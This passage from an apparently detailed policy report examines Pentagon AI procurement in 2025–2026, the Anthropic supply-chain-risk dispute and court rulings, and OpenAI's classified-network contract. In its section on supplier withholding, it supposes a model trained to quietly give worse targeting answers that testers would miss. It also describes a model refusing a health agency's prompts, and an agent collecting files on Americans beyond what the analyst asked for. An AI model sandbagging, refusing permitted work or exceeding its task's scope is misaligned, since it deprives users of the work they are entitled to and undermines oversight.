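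A developer can also restrict a model by training it to refuse certain requests. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, argues that Hegseth's order to use models free of usage policy constraints covers these technical guardrails as well as contract terms. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), she points out that a contract might permit a use that the supplier's safety system blocks, and asks which would prevail. Her reading is convincing, because a ban in the contract and a trained refusal have the same effect on an officer who needs an answer. It is less clear how the order applies to a model that declines because it lacks the facts or because the request looks illegal.

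Hegseth made no exception for existing contracts. According to Tillipman, the memo put Anthropic's arrangements with the Pentagon in conflict with the new standard, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February because the company refused to drop two of its limits.

### What the developers asked for in 2025

The developers had publicly stated some of what they wanted ten months before the memo. On February 6, 2025, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation asked the public for ideas for a national AI Action Plan, according to NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all replied in March. Their replies are public, unlike those to Task Force Lima, so they can be compared with what the government later adopted.

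Lehane (2025), writing for OpenAI, complained that federal security approval for cloud software took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in commercial practice. He proposed a faster route with fixed criteria. For example, a product might qualify if its maker was a US company, an outside firm had recently tried to break into the system, and the model ranked in the top 20 on a recognized test. He also proposed a temporary waiver to let agencies experiment with real data, which he estimated would give them new AI services about a year sooner. He wanted quicker security clearances for frontier developers and government money for custom models trained on classified data.

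Anthropic (2025) also wanted speed, but emphasized testing more. It asked the government to keep the AI Safety Institute and to have NIST develop national security tests for powerful models, working with developers and consulting the Pentagon. It urged the Pentagon to use "the full extent" of its existing authority to speed up AI research and purchasing. It also proposed a joint working group of defense and intelligence officials to recommend faster procurement rules that still kept "rigorous security and reliability standards".

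Google wanted some of the same things. Maginative's *Google Pushes for Pro-Innovation AI Policy* reports that the company called for modern procurement, efficient deployment and interoperable AI systems across government.

The table sets the requests by Lehane and Anthropic beside Hegseth's memo.

| Subject | Requests in March 2025 | Memo of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster authorization | OpenAI: approval by fixed criteria, with temporary waivers. Anthropic: remove barriers to rapid deployment | A board with power to waive rules, and faster acceptance of security approvals across offices |
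| Access to frontier models | OpenAI: quicker, more direct purchases from developers, and custom classified models. Anthropic: AI assistance for every government worker | New models within 30 days of release, and leading models for three million personnel at all classification levels |
| Computing | OpenAI: fund and secure computing for national security models. Anthropic: classified computing for government tests | "Substantial resources" for more computing, and standards for secure data centers |
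| Testing | OpenAI: ease "restrictive testing authorities". Anthropic: build up government testing for national security risks | Testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove |
| Military use limits | Neither company asked for any | No supplier limits on lawful military uses |

The last row is surprising, given how firmly Anthropic later defended its limits. Lehane's principles of "democratic AI" for OpenAI included preventing governments from using AI to amass power and control their citizens, but he did not turn this into a rule for the Pentagon. Anthropic came closer by asking the White House to build on the Biden administration's October 2024 framework for AI in national security, which prohibits some uses, such as tracking people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. But Anthropic recommended the framework as a way to support pilot projects and testing,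 and did not mention the prohibitions.

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on July 23, 2025. Its defense section called for a virtual proving ground for AI and autonomous systems, priority access to commercial computing in a national emergency, and a list of military workflows to automate first. It set no new limits on military use of AI. The list of workflows resembles Anthropic's proposal that the government identify every task in which its employees process text, images, audio or video and add AI to it. Anthropic wrote in *Thoughts on America’s AI Action Plan* that many of the plan's recommendations "reflect" the company's submission.

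Such a claim from an interested party is weak evidence, and listing tasks is a fairly obvious first step in automating them. Still, a developer's request could have influenced Hegseth's strategy through the Action Plan, because he described his orders as "aligned with" the plan. For instance, his standards for secure data centers follow one of its recommendations.

### Did the suppliers get what they wanted?

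Developers got much of what they asked for on speed, and some of the wording is similar. Lehane asked the government to remove "known blockers" to adoption, such as slow accreditation, restrictive testing and inflexible procurement. Hegseth's list of "blockers" includes security approvals, testing and contracting, in the same order. However, "blocker" is common software jargon, and most people who have tried to get software into the Pentagon would probably name these three obstacles. Task Force Lima had already recommended quicker security approvals in 2024.

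The Department of War memo leaves out the more distinctive parts of OpenAI's proposal. It contains no top-20 ranking, no fixed list of criteria, and no temporary waiver from the federal cloud program. Hegseth instead gave a board broad discretion. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had asked for new models to be in use within 30 days. The developers' access and earlier requests support the claim that they influenced the memo, but there is no distinctive matching text, and no official appears to have credited a developer with any part of it.

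Officials also had their own reasons for wanting speed. Lehane praised the Pentagon's "recent efforts" to modernize software buying, so those efforts predated his requests. Annett and Giordano (2026) recount in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Michael believed the department had long under-deployed AI and needed to integrate it rapidly. GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes his promise that the department would "match the velocity of America's AI industry".

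Hegseth and Michael would probably have produced much the same strategy if no developer had replied to the White House. Private advice could have affected details, such as the 30-day target, but the feedback companies gave under the July 2025 agreements is not public.

Parts of the strategy are also inconvenient for suppliers. Hegseth required modular systems, with interfaces open enough for another company to connect its product without the main contractor's help. This is consistent with Google's request for interoperability and helps any company trying to replace a rival, but it makes every model easier to replace, including Google's. The 30-day rule brings developers regular business but obliges them to support frequent updates on military networks.

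The memo is a clear defeat for developers that hoped to keep their use limits, and it gives those willing to drop them an advantage in competing for contracts. Hegseth's order was almost certainly aimed at "usage policies," the industry's own term for its rules on customers' conduct, which both OpenAI and Anthropic had cited when they announced their 2025 awards. The developers did influence the text in one sense, since the Pentagon would have had little reason to ban supplier limits if no supplier had set any.

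The evidence therefore suggests that officials wanted to move quickly regardless of the developers, and that they rejected the developers' limits on use. The developers benefited from the speed and may have encouraged it, but their public requests do not explain it.

### Who should decide on military uses?

Michael defends the rule by arguing that no single company should control "the rules and the policies of the United States military" (quoted in Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Voters can remove a president and members of Congress but have no say in who runs an AI company. Tech Policy Press' *AI and the Dangerous Fiction of All Lawful Use* criticizes the standard but acknowledges its appeal, since governments exist to serve the public interest and have a legal duty to protect citizens' rights.

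There is also a practical case for the rule. If the military uses four companies' models under four usage policies, what an officer may do with a model depends on which one is installed. A company might tighten its policy after the military has come to rely on its product, or disagree with a commander about what the policy means. The worst outcome for the Pentagon would be a supplier switching off its model during an operation.

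Critics reply that the law has not kept up with what AI can do. The Astral Codex Ten post *All Lawful Use* notes that Congress regulates the use of force in general, but only Pentagon policy specifically regulates autonomous weapons. A new secretary could loosen that policy, and "any lawful use" would then cover more than it did when the company signed.

Surveillance raises a similar problem. Government agencies can often buy commercial data about Americans, such as phone location records, without a warrant. This mattered less when analysts had to go through the records by hand. An agency could now use a language model to combine millions of them into profiles of individuals, perhaps without breaking any law.

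Tillipman is more concerned about who decides what is lawful. During an operation, the government interprets the law and acts on its interpretation. A contractor that disagrees usually has to seek a remedy after the disputed use has happened. Prototype agreements may offer even less protection, because the standard federal process for contract disputes does not cover them and the two sides would have to write a similar process into the agreement.

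Tillipman argues that Congress and the courts should settle questions about surveillance, targeting and intelligence oversight. She does not want AI companies to write the rules through contracts, because a company and the Pentagon can amend a contract without public debate.

The government could also write limits into its own contracts. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* argues that states should use defense purchasing to turn legal and policy goals into technical requirements, which would affect a system's design before deployment. This would answer Michael's objection, because public officials would choose the limits. Tillipman's worry about durability would remain, since the officials could later remove them.

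Michael is right that a private company is a poor permanent source of military rules. His argument would be much stronger if the Pentagon had replaced the suppliers' limits on use with public ones, but Hegseth's memo removes them without adding any. Until Congress acts, the main restraint on some of the most controversial uses is the department's own policy, which it can change.

### Did the Pentagon meet its deadlines?

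No standard "any lawful use" clause appears to be public, so it is unclear whether the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment met the July 8 deadline. A law firm wrote on LexBlog after the memo that the language had not yet been released. Several companies accepted the standard in agreements with the Pentagon in May 2026, so officials were applying it to at least some suppliers before the deadline. But Hegseth's order covered any contract for AI services, and there is no public count of how many include the language. Officials would also have to negotiate it separately into each prototype agreement, since those fall outside the ordinary procurement rules.

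The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, proposed a similar rule and then partly backed down. An early draft of its AI clause would have given the government an irrevocable license to use a system "for any lawful Government purpose". According to Tillipman, the draft also barred AI systems from refusing requests because of a supplier's discretionary policies. GSA then invited comments and by June had pulled back from that license, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes. EPIC (2026), a privacy group that commented on both drafts, welcomed the removal of a requirement that AI systems produce outputs for "all lawful purposes".

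However, Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that GSA's final clause, effective October 19, overrides any conflicting company policy or terms of service. Companies and civil society groups could both comment on the drafts, and it is unclear whose objections persuaded GSA to drop the broader language. Hegseth set the Pentagon's rule by memo, apparently without a similar public consultation.

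The objectivity benchmarks, due on April 9, do not appear to be public either. The nearest published text is the October 20 memo on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", which gives contract officials templates for documenting requirements, instructing bidders and writing contract terms. Harper reports that compliance with the underlying White House directives is mandatory, but that Pentagon components may tailor the language to the risk of each purchase. Officials must get enough information from the contractor to judge whether a model complies, whereas a benchmark would test the model's answers.

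The October memo also came from a different line of authority. It carries out President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" and the White House budget director's instructions to all agencies in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025). According to GovExec (2025), agencies had until March 11, 2026, to make the internal updates needed to comply. The Pentagon's templates came seven months after that deadline, although the Pentagon may have changed other internal rules in time.

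The review of existing guidance had no deadline, and there is little evidence of how far it has gone. The Department of the Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* cites both Hegseth's strategy and the older Defense Department strategy for data, analytics and AI adoption among its authorities. At least one service was therefore still relying on earlier policy after the January memo.

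## Anthropic's refusal and the supply-chain risk designation

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its model, Claude, for every lawful purpose, and kept its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Within a week Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. A federal judge in California struck down one designation in August, but an appeals court in Washington upheld the other in September, so the Pentagon can still exclude Claude.

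### What Anthropic's terms already allowed

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon. In it, Judge Rita Lin set out facts that the two sides mostly did not dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, through other companies' platforms.

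Those companies had agreed to a usage policy with fewer restrictions than the one for ordinary customers. By January 2026 this policy permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. The two prohibitions had been in it from the start.

The Pentagon did not treat them as a security problem at the time. Its counterintelligence agency gave Anthropic a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in June 2025 officials approved Claude for sensitive unclassified work.

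### Why the talks failed

In fall 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Hegseth's January memo later applied this position to all suppliers. The Intercept ties the final break to a follow-up deal for classified networks.

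Anthropic gave up all but two of its restrictions. Between December 4 and March 4, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. On January 15, Amodei sent a detailed explanation of the guardrails he wanted. He wrote that they came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, not from doubts about the Pentagon's expertise. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

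Less is known about what the Pentagon offered in return. Michael asked Anthropic to trust the "principle of all lawful use cases", but the court did not reproduce the drafts. Lin's account of the talks includes neither a written acknowledgement of existing law nor a seat on an advisory body.

Neither acknowledging surveillance law in the contract nor giving Anthropic a seat on an advisory body would have done much to limit how the Pentagon used its AI. The Pentagon has to obey surveillance law whether or not a contract acknowledges it, and Amodei had complained that the law had gaps. Anthropic could already reach officials under its July 2025 agreement. An advisory seat would have given it another way to do so, but no power to refuse a use.

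The two sides also discussed exceptions. Michael stated in a court declaration that, at a December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call the company "in real time" to get one. In his memo justifying the designation, he called this a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Still, if Michael's account is right, the arrangement was a poor fit for combat, because an officer with two minutes to respond to an incoming attack can't wait to reach a company by phone.

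Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors and none of them had raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous for the Pentagon to use and essential to it.

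Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation.

The talks continued after Hegseth signed the formal determination. The next day, March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" and appears to have attached new contract language. That language is not public, so it is unclear which side had moved, but the email suggests Michael thought some wording on the two limits might satisfy both sides.

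### What a supply chain risk designation does

The power exists to stop hostile parties from reaching military systems through suppliers. Congress passed the first of the two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, after concerns in 2010 that a globalized technology industry had left the Pentagon open to attack. The secretary can use it to bar a company's products from national security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and control, or weapons. The bar also covers subcontractors.

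Before excluding a supplier as a supply-chain risk, the defense secretary must consult procurement officials and determine in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also tell congressional committees which alternatives the Pentagon considered. Pentagon regulations also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence.

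For other contractors, the effect depends on where they use the product. A company that sells the Army intelligence software that runs on Claude would have to replace Claude to keep its contract. The law does not cover a boot manufacturer's use of Claude for its payroll.

Hegseth's announcement went much further. He declared that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic, a ban that would have covered the boot maker. Government lawyers later conceded that this part of the order had no statutory basis.

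The designation still hurt business. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stood, it could lose at least half of its revenue from defense-related clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. Trade associations told the court that their members had lost contracts and did not know what to do about products that already contained work done with Claude.

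The second designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic (2026) pointed out in its appeal brief that this legal authority is separate from the one behind the first designation, so it had to challenge the second in a different court. News reports that a judge "overturned" the designation are therefore right only about the first one.

| | First designation | Second designation |
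|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, from the 2018 act |
| Court | Federal district court in northern California | Federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Judge suspended it on March 26 | Court declined to suspend it on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2 votes to 1, September 25 |
| Position in late November 2026 | Struck down | In force, with a request for rehearing pending |

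The laws also define the risk differently. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, while the 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. An American company with no hostile intent fits the 2018 definition more easily, which probably explains some of the difference between the rulings.

### How two courts reached opposite results

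Judge Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied the company notice and a chance to respond. She read the definition of supply-chain risk in section 3252 as covering secret sabotage, and found that Anthropic, which had stated its terms openly, did not meet it.

Lin also faulted the government's documentation. Its whole rationale was a four-page memo by Michael, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. While negotiating with Anthropic, Michael had also provided the risk assessment that the regulations assign to the under secretary for intelligence. Nothing in the record discussed a less intrusive measure, such as not buying Claude, which Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to do.

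The appeals court was much more favorable to the Pentagon. In April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

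In the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Rao, held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorized (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

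The courts also disagreed about why Hegseth acted. The appeals court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech, as the title of Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) indicates. The government had made a similar argument in California, saying it would have assessed the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently. Lin rejected this because the Pentagon had worked under the limits for two years, and nobody there had raised a supply chain risk until the dispute became public.

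The evidence Lin describes favors her side of this argument. Michael's memo lists Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. But Hegseth had set his deadline for Anthropic to accept a contract term, and it's hard to imagine the designation if the company had accepted it, however rude its executives had been.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier criticized the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress's own words described different threats. The court had not ruled on the request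 by November 20. That day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case. He based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

It is unclear whether the government appealed the August ruling in California, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) said it was expected to. An earlier appeal, against Lin's March order, had been on hold while both sides waited for the Washington court.

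### Support from OpenAI and Google employees

Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit on March 13. In California, Lin cited a brief in which 38 employees of major AI companies argued that the government's actions would chill "professional debate" among the people who best understand the technology and its potential for "catastrophic misuse".

The OpenAI and Google employees' support for Anthropic, a competitor, was unusual, especially as OpenAI had just signed its own agreement for classified networks. But they filed the brief in their personal capacities, and neither company is on the appeals court's list of those who submitted briefs. The brief does not show that either company asked the Pentagon for similar limits.

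Most of the other outside briefs in Washington also supported Anthropic, including those from retired senior officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians and technology trade associations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed the only outside brief supporting the government.

### The removal of Claude

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, or by about September 1. The order also applied to defense contractors.

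Lin's injunction of March 26 interrupted this. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* noted reports in April that the administration was complying, and that government employees and contractors could keep using Claude. However, the injunction did not cover the second designation or stop the Pentagon from lawfully changing suppliers.

Accounts also differ on whether the Pentagon canceled its contracts with Anthropic. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, it canceled them after the March notice. Government lawyers told Lin that the government had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts, and she attributed this to her injunction.

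On September 3, a week after Lin's final ruling, Michael posted that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). He was right because of the second designation. Three weeks later, Huamani reported that the appeals ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude, so the removal was apparently unfinished more than three weeks after its original deadline. In October it was still unclear whether the removal was complete.

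The military meanwhile kept using Anthropic's technology. According to The Intercept, The Wall Street Journal reported in March that Central Command had used it in the bombing of Iran, including for "target identification". Hegseth had allowed up to six months for the transition, although The Intercept presents this use as happening despite his ban. The National Security Agency's access to the newer Mythos model that April is harder to reconcile with the designation, because other Pentagon offices were under orders to remove Claude.

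### Could a supplier withhold its model during an operation?

Michael first argued that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during a military operation. In a March 17 declaration, he called it "reasonably likely" that the company's leaders would alter the model or shut it off. Anthropic answered that it has no way to access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon or its contractor has installed it, and the government produced no evidence to the contrary. A week later, Michael wrote only about the risk from updates. Government lawyers eventually told the court that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

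The argument about updates is stronger. Developers replace a model by training a new one, and nobody can fully determine what the new model has learned. In theory, a company that objects to autonomous weapons could train the next Claude to give slightly worse answers about targeting. Testers might miss this because a vague answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

The harm could occur without bad faith. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic helped fix the problem, and nothing in the record indicates that the agency suspected malice. But a refusal that would delay a health agency for a few days could lead to deaths in a battle. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) describes the danger as the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a supplier of critical AI reserves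 control over lawful military uses.

This is a good reason to keep a second supplier ready and test every new version, but a much weaker reason to blacklist Anthropic in particular. The government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than any other "black box" model, so the same worry applies to models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before approving it, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Michael had begun an audit of the existing software, but the government did not claim to have found any tampering.

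The remaining difference was trust. Michael said that an unnamed Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in an operation. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. An official could reasonably still feel uneasy about relying on Anthropic, but the Pentagon could have responded by buying from another company.

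### Reliability and the gaps in surveillance law

Amodei objected that Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could cause. He did not argue that such weapons are always wrong. Language models sometimes act against their developers' intentions, which is more dangerous when they carry out tasks with little supervision. Anthropic had trained and tested Claude, so it was in a good position to know the model's faults.

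The Pentagon could reply that the officials who review autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09 can reject Claude if it performs badly. If those reviews work, Anthropic's limit would rarely matter. But the company had some reason to doubt that the reviews would be enough, because the waiver power in Hegseth's January memo appears to cover them, and such a waiver would not remove a limit written into a contract.

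On surveillance, Amodei told Michael that AI makes things possible that "existing law was not written to address". He also warned that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". For example, an analyst might ask an AI agent to map an overseas suspect's contacts, and the agent could follow the links through several databases and return files on 40 Americans nobody had asked about.

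Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and CDT, supported this part of Anthropic's case (ACLU and CDT, 2026). They told the appeals court that the Pentagon and other agencies already hold immense datasets of sensitive information. They argued that using AI tools on that data could invade privacy, discourage free speech and lead to discriminatory profiling, and that current law was inadequate to prevent this.

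Anthropic's reliability argument is the stronger basis for a contract term, because it depends on technical facts that the supplier knows best. A limit based on it could also end once the model passes agreed tests. Its surveillance argument is at least as serious, but it concerns a gap in the law that affects every model the Pentagon uses. A limit in Anthropic's terms would have left the Pentagon free to carry out the same surveillance with a competitor's model.

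### Did the limits ever restrict the Pentagon?

Until 2026, the terms that governed the Pentagon's use of Claude included Anthropic's two use limits. The limits meet all four tests of influence: Anthropic had access, it asked for the limits, the terms contained them, and a federal court attributes them to the company. The public record shows no other frontier developer achieving this with the Pentagon up to that point. But the limits were contract terms accepted by the Pentagon's platform suppliers. They never became Pentagon policy, and they did not cover any other company's model.

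It is unclear whether the policy's restrictions changed what anyone did. Judge Lin's order describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce technically. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt, but the company can't see the scores or the prompts. The Intercept reported that when Bloomberg asked Amodei whether Claude had played a part in an airstrike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren, he did not know.

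If a Pentagon office had broken Anthropic's limits, the company would probably have learned of it only from a leak or another contractor. No public evidence shows that the limits stopped a mission. The reported use of Claude to identify targets in Iran does not show a breach, since the ban was on lethal autonomous warfare and a person may have approved each strike. Still, the Pentagon evidently thought the limits could matter, because it spent months trying to remove them. A lawyer who read the contract before approving a project could enforce them without Anthropic ever knowing.

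Anthropic's later attempt to keep the limits meets the tests of access and prior request about as well as any attempt could, because Amodei negotiated directly with the under secretary for three months and met the secretary. It fails the test of matching text because the two sides reached no new agreement and the Pentagon's standard was the opposite of what he had asked for.

Anthropic's resistance may have hardened the Pentagon's rule. The dispute was already under way when Hegseth wrote his January memo, and news reports at the time linked his remark that the Pentagon would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars" to the talks with the company. These reports are some evidence that he had the dispute in mind, but no drafter has confirmed that it led to the "any lawful use" order.

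The refusal had a mixed effect on later contracts. On the day of Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI reportedly finalized an agreement that it says contains limits on the same two subjects. A June 2026 clause against supplier shut-offs addresses the fear Michael expressed in his first declaration. Both came after Anthropic's refusal, but that alone doesn't show that the refusal caused them.

Congress does not appear to have written either of Anthropic's limits into law. The October bill from Senators Banks and Gillibrand mainly covers what large AI suppliers must disclose to the Pentagon. Its main provisions would not ban the two uses or protect a supplier that refuses to support them.

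The clearest effect so far is on other companies that might want use limits of their own. The D.C. Circuit has accepted that a supplier's open refusal of contract terms can support its exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. Unless the full court reverses the ruling, a developer that asks for a use limit risks losing both its military customers and its place in other contractors' products.

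## OpenAI's February 2026 agreement for classified networks

On February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that he was designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI also obtained contract language on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects on which Anthropic's talks had failed. Most of that language restates existing rules. The main exception is a March 2 amendment on commercially bought data about Americans. This amendment is the best public example of Pentagon officials negotiating a use limit because a frontier developer asked for one.

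According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the talks began on the Wednesday of that week and the deal was signed on the Friday. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later told employees that the company shouldn't have rushed and that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", Axios reported. The deal amended the prototype agreement that OpenAI had signed in 2025. OpenAI published excerpts the day after the signing, but neither side has released the full text.

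### Which clauses go beyond existing rules

The table compares the published wording with the law and Pentagon policy of the time. "US persons" is a legal term that covers citizens, permanent residents and American companies.

| Subject | What the published terms rule out | Compared with existing rules |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons (February 27) | Independently directing them where law or policy "requires human control" | Restates them |
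| High-stakes decisions (February 27) | Taking over decisions that already need a human's approval | Restates them |
| Private information (February 27) | "Unconstrained monitoring" of US persons, as consistent with surveillance law | Restates them |
| Domestic surveillance (March 2) | Intentional surveillance of US persons, "consistent with applicable laws" | Mostly restates them |
| Commercially bought data (March 2) | Deliberately tracking or monitoring US persons with it | Adds a limit of disputed size |
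| Intelligence agencies (March 2) | Use by agencies such as the NSA without a further agreement | Adds a limit, if the contract contains it |

The weapons clause applies only where some other rule already requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each strike, and no statute bans lethal autonomous weapons, as Warren (2026) pointed out in a July letter to Hegseth. The clause would probably not stop the Pentagon from using an OpenAI model in a weapon that had passed the directive's senior reviews.

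The contract also repeats the directive's requirement for rigorous testing. The clause cites the directive by its date, January 25, 2023, which may have given OpenAI a small advantage. If Hegseth loosened the directive, OpenAI could argue that the 2023 testing rule still applied to its models.

OpenAI makes that argument about the whole contract, saying that it refers to laws and policies "as they exist today". The Astral Codex Ten post disputes this. The opening permission covers whatever "applicable law" allows and gives no date, and a national security lawyer consulted for the post was very skeptical that the permitted uses would stay the same if the law changed. Based on the published text, the critics have the better argument, except perhaps about the directive.

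OpenAI added a third "red line", high-stakes automated decisions, to the two it shared with Anthropic. It gave "social credit" systems, which score citizens on their behavior, as an example. But the agreement's clause covers only decisions that existing rules require a human to approve. For example, if those rules require an officer to sign the denial of a security clearance, the model can't deny one by itself.

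The February language on surveillance lists legal authorities that the Pentagon already had to follow, including the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) and Executive Order 12333. The order lets intelligence agencies collect communications abroad even when they pick up Americans' data incidentally. *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) quotes Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, objecting that a ban on "unconstrained" monitoring is "not a complete prohibition". Another sentence allows use in domestic law enforcement where it is permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act, the main limit on using the military as police, and other laws.

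OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, Katrina Mulligan, said the company accepted the Pentagon's "all lawful uses" wording but "required" the Pentagon to name the relevant laws in the contract. If so, OpenAI influenced the February text, but the Pentagon gave up almost nothing it could lawfully do.

### The March amendment

The biggest gap in the February text was commercial data, which agencies can lawfully buy and analyze with AI. The clause referred only to "private information", which Axios interpreted as not covering location records, browsing histories and financial data bought from brokers.

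After a public backlash, Altman approached Under Secretary Emil Michael to rework the contract. By the evening of March 2 they had agreed on new language but had not formally signed it. The new language prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of US persons and states that the Pentagon "understands" this to prohibit deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with commercially acquired personal information.

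This goes further than the law. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, called it a new and needed restriction if the Pentagon carries it out in good faith. It also bears on past Pentagon conduct. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* reports that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) bought Americans' location data without a warrant, and that the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden the agency's lawyers had approved.

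Carson then imagined how an "evil" Pentagon lawyer might get around the clause:

- "Surveillance" has a technical meaning in FISA, which the clause cites. The lawyer could say that it means intercepting communications, so studying purchased records doesn't count.
- "Tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time. A single search for everyone who visited a certain mosque and then booked a trip to New York might be neither.
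- The Pentagon only "understands" the limit to prohibit these things, which is arguably weaker than a plain prohibition.

The argument about searches seems the most dangerous to me in practice, because an AI system could run thousands of one-off searches and achieve much the same result as continuous monitoring. The argument from FISA is weaker. If using purchased data could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the words about commercial data would be pointless, and courts usually avoid readings that make part of a contract meaningless. (Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, though other lawyers raised similar doubts.)

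The word "intentionally" narrows the surveillance clause further. To show a breach, OpenAI would have to prove what the user intended as well as what the model did, so carelessness would probably not be enough. Tillipman warns that the published text does not define domestic surveillance, so the Pentagon could argue that files on Americans produced during a broader task fall outside the ban.

The clause probably does not apply to the earlier example of the AI agent that returned files on 40 Americans, because the analyst did not intend to spy on them. OpenAI's wording therefore covers deliberate abuse better than the unintended collection that Amodei had warned Michael about.

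### Did the contract exclude the NSA?

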